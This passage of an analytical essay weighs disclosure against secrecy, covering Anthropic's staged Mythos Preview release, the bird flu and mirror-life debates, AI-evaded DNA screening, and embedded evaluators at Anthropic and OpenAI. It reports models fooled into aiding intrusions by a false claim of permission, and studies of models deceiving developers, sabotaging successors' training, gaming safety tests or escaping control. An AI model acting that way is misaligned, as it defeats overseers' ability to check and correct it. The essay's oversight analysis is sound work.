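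Anthropic widened access in stages. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to expand access further in the United States and abroad. In October it let security teams anywhere it operates apply to a new programme with three levels of access. Fixes remained slow. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 629 patches.

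Other critics think restricting access was pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two older closed models. He told the models he had permission, and they flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren concludes that governments can't keep dangerous models from bad actors and should improve security instead. Aspen Digital criticises the American government for restricting models when it could be helping hospitals and utilities to use them. The Commerce Department had restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newer models in June and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

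Uren is right that ordinary hacking doesn't require the best model. But Anthropic was only trying to delay attackers, and Mosk's results suggest that its partners made good use of their four-month head start.

### Biology's slow defences

Defences against disease take much longer to develop and distribute than software patches, which is why Amodei singled out biology in his reply to the industry letter on open weights. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccine arrived about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but a year later only about half of the world's people were fully vaccinated. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine against HIV.

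An invented example shows how speed affects the choice. Suppose attackers would take 20 years to think of a method themselves, and a public warning would cut this to 5. Defenders start work when they learn of the danger, which without a warning happens at the first attack. The table shows how long people are exposed.

| | Defence takes 4 months, like a patch | Defence takes 10 years, like a difficult vaccine |
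|---|---|---|
| Silence | 4 months, from year 20 | 10 years, from year 20 |
| Private warning to defenders | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Public warning | Not exposed | 5 years, from year 5 |

If a defence can be put in place quickly, a public warning works as well as a private one and also reaches defenders whom nobody thought to tell. When the defence is slow, a public warning halves the exposure compared with silence, but the danger begins 15 years sooner. A private warning is much better in that case if it stays private for 10 years. If attackers would have found the method within 5 years anyway, the public warning does not make anything worse.

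#### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Fouchier described his result at a conference in September, before publishing it, so the finding was already public and the dispute was about whether to publish the methods.

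That December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists and health officials who needed the full papers would still get them, but nobody had a working system for this, and officials found it hard to design one. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and voted to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to the journal. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

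Supporters of publication argued that health officials could use the results to recognise dangerous viruses in birds. This was a real benefit, but early recognition doesn't protect people who have no vaccine. Two groups had succeeded independently and many people had already seen the papers, which weakened the case for withholding the details. No misuse is known to have followed publication, although the researchers couldn't have counted on that in 2012. Flu scientists had meanwhile agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

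#### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things normally use. They feared that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and wrote that nobody should create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Nobody could make such bacteria yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade.

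Well-meaning researchers were the people most likely to create mirror bacteria first, and some of the scientists who gave the warning ten years ahead had worked towards that goal themselves. The quickest defence was for laboratories to stop the work and for funders to refuse to pay for it, which they could hardly do without knowing why. The scientists also published a long technical report so that other experts could check their reasoning. The warning created an attention hazard, because it alerted potential attackers to a danger that few people had thought about, but for now the difficulty of the work limits what a hostile reader can do with it.

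#### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make custom DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software often missed. They worked only on computers and didn't make any of the proteins.

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues treated the finding like a software flaw. Before publishing the study in *Science* in October 2025, they told the makers of the screening software and other specialists in confidence and spent months helping them develop an update. The updated software caught about 97% of the altered sequences that were most likely to work.

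The published paper explains the problem and the fix but omits some of the information needed to repeat the work. The nonprofit IBBIS keeps the sensitive data and some of the code, sorts them into tiers by how dangerous they are, and decides who may have them. *Science* agreed to this arrangement, which is close to what the advisory board had wanted for the bird flu papers but could not set up in time. The study is also an exception to the rule that biological defences are slow, because its defence was software. That software offers no protection, though, if a DNA company doesn't install the update or doesn't screen its orders at all.

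### When an early warning beats silence

A public warning is most likely to do more good than silence when defenders can act on it, it reveals little about the method, and others are close to the same finding. The five cases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Case | Could defenders act quickly? | How much method came out? | Were others close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Partly, with imperfect detectors | Most of it, in OpenAI's paper | Yes, students copied it in six months |
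| Mythos Preview | Yes, where someone could write and install patches | Little | Yes, GPT-5.5 the same month and GLM-5.3 by August |
| Bird flu | Partly, by watching for similar viruses | Little at first, then all of it | Yes, two groups had already succeeded |
| Mirror life | Yes, by not doing the work | Little, since nobody knows how to do it yet | No, but some researchers were working towards it |
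| DNA screening | Yes, by updating software | Little, apart from the restricted data | Probably, since the design tools were widely available |

Mythos Preview is a strong case for announcing a dangerous capability, but a much weaker one for releasing the model immediately. Banks and governments could act on the announcement alone, whereas a release would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day. GPT-2 is nearly the opposite case, because withholding the weights caused little delay once OpenAI had published the method.

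Mirror life does not meet the third condition, but the warning about it was probably still right. How close others are matters mainly when they are hostile, because silence then avoids giving them a hint. If they are careless or unaware of the danger, silence lets them continue the work.

The owner of a secret also can't easily tell how close others are to discovering it. Cheng and colleagues forecast six to twelve months and were wrong by at least three months. The harm from such mistakes varies by field. A software company that wrongly thinks attackers are close will patch some flaws sooner than necessary, but a biologist who makes the same mistake and publishes a warning may give somebody the idea years before there is a vaccine.

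## Selected reviewers instead of the public

PHP's developers left a known flaw unfixed for about two years, and during most of that time no outsider was threatening to publish it. Premise 5 is that secrecy often leaves flaws unfixed, because it weakens the secret-keeper's incentive to fix them and hides the failure to do so. If that is true, someone besides the secret-keeper needs to look, either the public or a few chosen reviewers who promise to keep most of what they see secret. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let such reviewers work in their offices.

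### Why organisations hide too much

According to Cybersecurity Wiki, Swire's second paper on disclosure, from the mid-2000s, treated an owner's security motives for secrecy as largely independent of its competitive ones. An owner may therefore hide a flaw for competitive reasons even when disclosing it would make people safer.

Suppose that publishing a flaw would prevent $10 million of damage. The company would bear only $1 million of it, in refunds and lost goodwill, but publishing would cost the company $3 million in sales lost to a rival. If it says nothing, it comes out $2 million ahead and its users lose $9 million. The company therefore has a financial reason to keep the flaw secret, even if nobody there believes that secrecy protects anyone.

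Swire discussed a similar problem with companies that lose their customers' personal data, since the customers suffer much of the harm. He suggested that companies write to customers about serious breaches but report lesser ones only to an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. The company would still have to deal with the lesser breaches, because the agency would know about them. Swire worried about excessive secrecy, but he didn't think the remedy always had to be public.

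Competition can also lead a company to be more open, for example by publishing a standard so that programmers will write software for it. In *Swire on Disclosure, Redux*, Shostack quotes Swire's finding that open-source and proprietary software differ less in what they disclose than most commentators had believed.

Premise 5 tends to be true, but it has many exceptions. Mozilla kept hundreds of Firefox flaws private and fixed them quickly. OpenSSL's code was public, but for years hardly anyone paid for its upkeep. How much the owner suffers from a failure probably matters more than secrecy, though secrecy makes it easier for the owner to escape the consequences.

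A recent case at Anthropic gives some evidence for the second half of the premise, that secrecy hides failure. In August 2026 the company published a report on the risks of its models and gave a fuller private version to METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

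METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it left out the company's own doubts. The public learned of them because an outsider had read both the public and nonpublic versions.

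### The Moynihan Commission

Government agencies hide too much even though they have no competitors who could take their customers. In 1994 Congress set up a commission on government secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its unanimous report, published in March 1997, called secrecy a form of regulation. Citizens can read ordinary regulations, but they usually don't know what the government is keeping secret from them.

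In 1995 alone, officials made about 400,000 decisions to classify something as Top Secret, a label meant for information whose release would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. It is hard to believe that so many items deserved it. Officials may lose their careers for releasing the wrong document but face no consequences for classifying too much. Classification can also spare them embarrassment. The commission found that agencies too often used it to keep the public from understanding how they made policy. It also thought that excessive secrecy endangered the secrets that mattered, because people stop respecting a label that is used too often.

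Moynihan later gave an extreme example, the Venona project. Starting in the 1940s, its American codebreakers read some of the Soviet Union's wartime spy messages, which helped to expose Klaus Fuchs. Citing a 1949 FBI memorandum, Moynihan argued that the army had decided not to tell President Truman about the project. By then, Moscow had learned of it from Soviet agents, so if Moynihan was right, the army was keeping from the president something the Soviet government already knew. Historians dispute how much Truman knew.

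The commission wanted to limit secrecy rather than abolish it. Under its proposed law, which Congress never passed, officials would have left information unclassified when they seriously doubted that it needed protection. Most secrets would have expired after ten years unless an agency justified keeping them, and nearly all would have expired after thirty.

### Which parts of public scrutiny do the work

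"Broad scrutiny" combines several things that a company could offer separately: many reviewers, reviewers who think differently from one another, independence from the company, deep access to its systems, and freedom to publish.

Suppose a reviewer with full access has a 20% chance of noticing a certain flaw. If ten reviewers work independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will notice it. If all ten use the same checklist and miss the same things, the chance stays at 20%. If the company doesn't let them see the part of the system that contains the flaw, the chance is zero, however many reviewers there are.

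In the cases so far, a single person or a small team usually made the important discovery. Three researchers broke the image defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Freund found the xz backdoor alone, after noticing that some logins were slow. The American government chose five experts to examine the Skipjack cipher. They approved it, and it has held up well, but somebody else found the flaw in the chip that contained it. Having many reviewers seems to matter mainly because it makes it more likely that the right person is among them. No company would have appointed Freund as its reviewer, so a small, carefully chosen panel would have left him out. Public scrutiny lets people like him review without being appointed.

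The panel can get much deeper access in exchange. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm inside the company before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Whether anyone would notice depends on the company's monitoring, which a tester can't judge from the model alone.

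Independence and freedom to publish matter after a reviewer has found a problem. Software companies fix flaws faster when they expect someone to publish them on a known date, and a reviewer who can only write a confidential memo can't put that pressure on a company.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started doing this with METR. It said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

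Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools much like that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

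Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The detailed terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior. The table compares these two agreements with the one Anthropic announced in October.

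| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to the company's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can have removed | Information in agreed categories, as Anthropic judges them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
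| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing learned from employees, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| What the assessor can tell the public about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

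OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce warns that its access isn't comparable to an OpenAI employee's. It will be able to test at least one internal model without saying anything publicly about the results, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. That committee is a useful extra reader, but it is part of the organisation under review.

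In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. METR's first job at OpenAI, for example, is to look for bad behavior in one very large training run, though it can set its own priorities there. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that the firm values its independence.

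### What redaction did to METR's findings

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can remove. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

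METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Scores on one index of ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate was 1.4.

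Readers can weigh those numbers for themselves, but not much of the other evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion is most useful for evidence of that kind.

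In this case Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. This may be because the assessment began in August, before that announcement.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions also fits both of Swire's motives. Rivals who learned its methods would compete better, and if faster AI development is dangerous, their faster progress would also make the world less safe. Both motives may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text Anthropic would have released if it had no competitors.

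A reviewer's formal rights don't always predict how much the company will interfere. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. But they had seen only the company's internal report, so there was less to redact. Reviewers with deeper access can find more, including more that the company wants to protect.

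### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what an evaluator learns inside a company comes from employees, who know which tests failed and which worries their managers dismissed. An event at OpenAI a few weeks before its November announcement raised doubts about how freely employees there can talk.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he objected that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.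 OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that shares secrets with outsiders needs rules about who may tell them what, and a researcher with good motives can break those rules. Outsiders can't judge the two accounts without seeing the messages, which is the same problem that embedded evaluators are supposed to solve. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, employees who are unsure what they may share will probably tell evaluators less.

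This makes the rule in Apollo's agreement about what employees say more important. The rule sensibly stops an evaluator from publishing office gossip as a finding, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked, and in a small team the company may be able to guess who. A promise not to punish employees for good-faith conversations with approved evaluators would help, if someone outside the company could enforce it.

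### Government testing

A government can examine a model without depending on the developer for money or office space, and it can keep dangerous details secret. But it may not tell the public much. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that the American and British AI institutes had tested early and final versions of its o3 model (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). OpenAI added that it described outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant. Governments can also publish their own findings, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos Preview and America's CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

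In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice. The government had used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited the release of another at the government's request.

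By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government has good reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. Developers could train their models to pass a published test, and a list of the dangerous things a model can do might help someone do them. But neither reason applies to the procedure, including who decides, what the standards are and how a company can appeal. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government delayed a model because it was dangerous or because a competitor had better connections. Moynihan's commission meant this kind of problem when it called secrecy a form of regulation.

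### Who checks the reviewers

The best argument for selected review is that some important evidence needs to be examined but is too dangerous to publish. An evaluator can study an unreleased model, or an unfixed flaw in its safeguards, without giving attackers access to either. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

The added risk of a leak seems modest. If 3,000 people already know a company's secrets, adding six reviewers increases the number by 0.2%. Evaluators can also limit which of their staff know each secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. But an evaluator also gives attackers a second target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers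 stole a password-like key to its account for public AI models, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and it treated both incidents as near misses.

A more serious worry is capture, in which reviewers come to share the interests of the people they review. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would normally have to step aside. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have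 a legal right to access, and a bank can't dismiss them for writing a harsh report.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it accepts free use of the companies' models and needs their permission to examine closed ones. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several past assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, done with no company involvement. Those developers publish their weights, so they can't punish an evaluator by withdrawing access.

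Even an honest reviewer has limited expertise. Apollo's team will look for models that secretly work against their developers, and may not notice that a model gives dangerous medical advice. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, warned in October that someone who tests only a model can miss what it does when other software lets it act as an agent, EconoTimes reports. A company can bring in several specialists, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, but someone still has to think of every specialism that might matter.

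In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" companies' claims about whether their AI systems might try to escape human control. There are no settled methods for measuring this, and companies may have trained their models, perhaps without meaning to, to do well on the tests whose results they report. These problems would remain even if the reviewers were unbiased and well informed. Cotra thinks the evidence itself should be public so that people can work out what good standards would be.

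An accountant's signature is informative because accountants broadly agree on what he should have checked. METR's conclusion about Anthropic is less informative, because other experts might interpret the same evidence differently and can't see most of it. A second evaluator with the same access could at least show whether METR's judgement was unusual, although if Anthropic chose both, they might miss the same problems.

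Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. If a government chose and paid the evaluators and guaranteed their access, that would meet much of Gyges's objection. It would meet less of Cotra's unless the evidence was also eventually made public. Time limits like those Moynihan's commission wanted for classified documents would suit redactions in evaluators' reports, though ten years is far too long for AI. A redaction that hides a training method from rivals is no longer needed once they have developed the method themselves, which may take only a year or so. When the redaction was lifted, outsiders could read the evidence and judge how well the reviewers had interpreted it.
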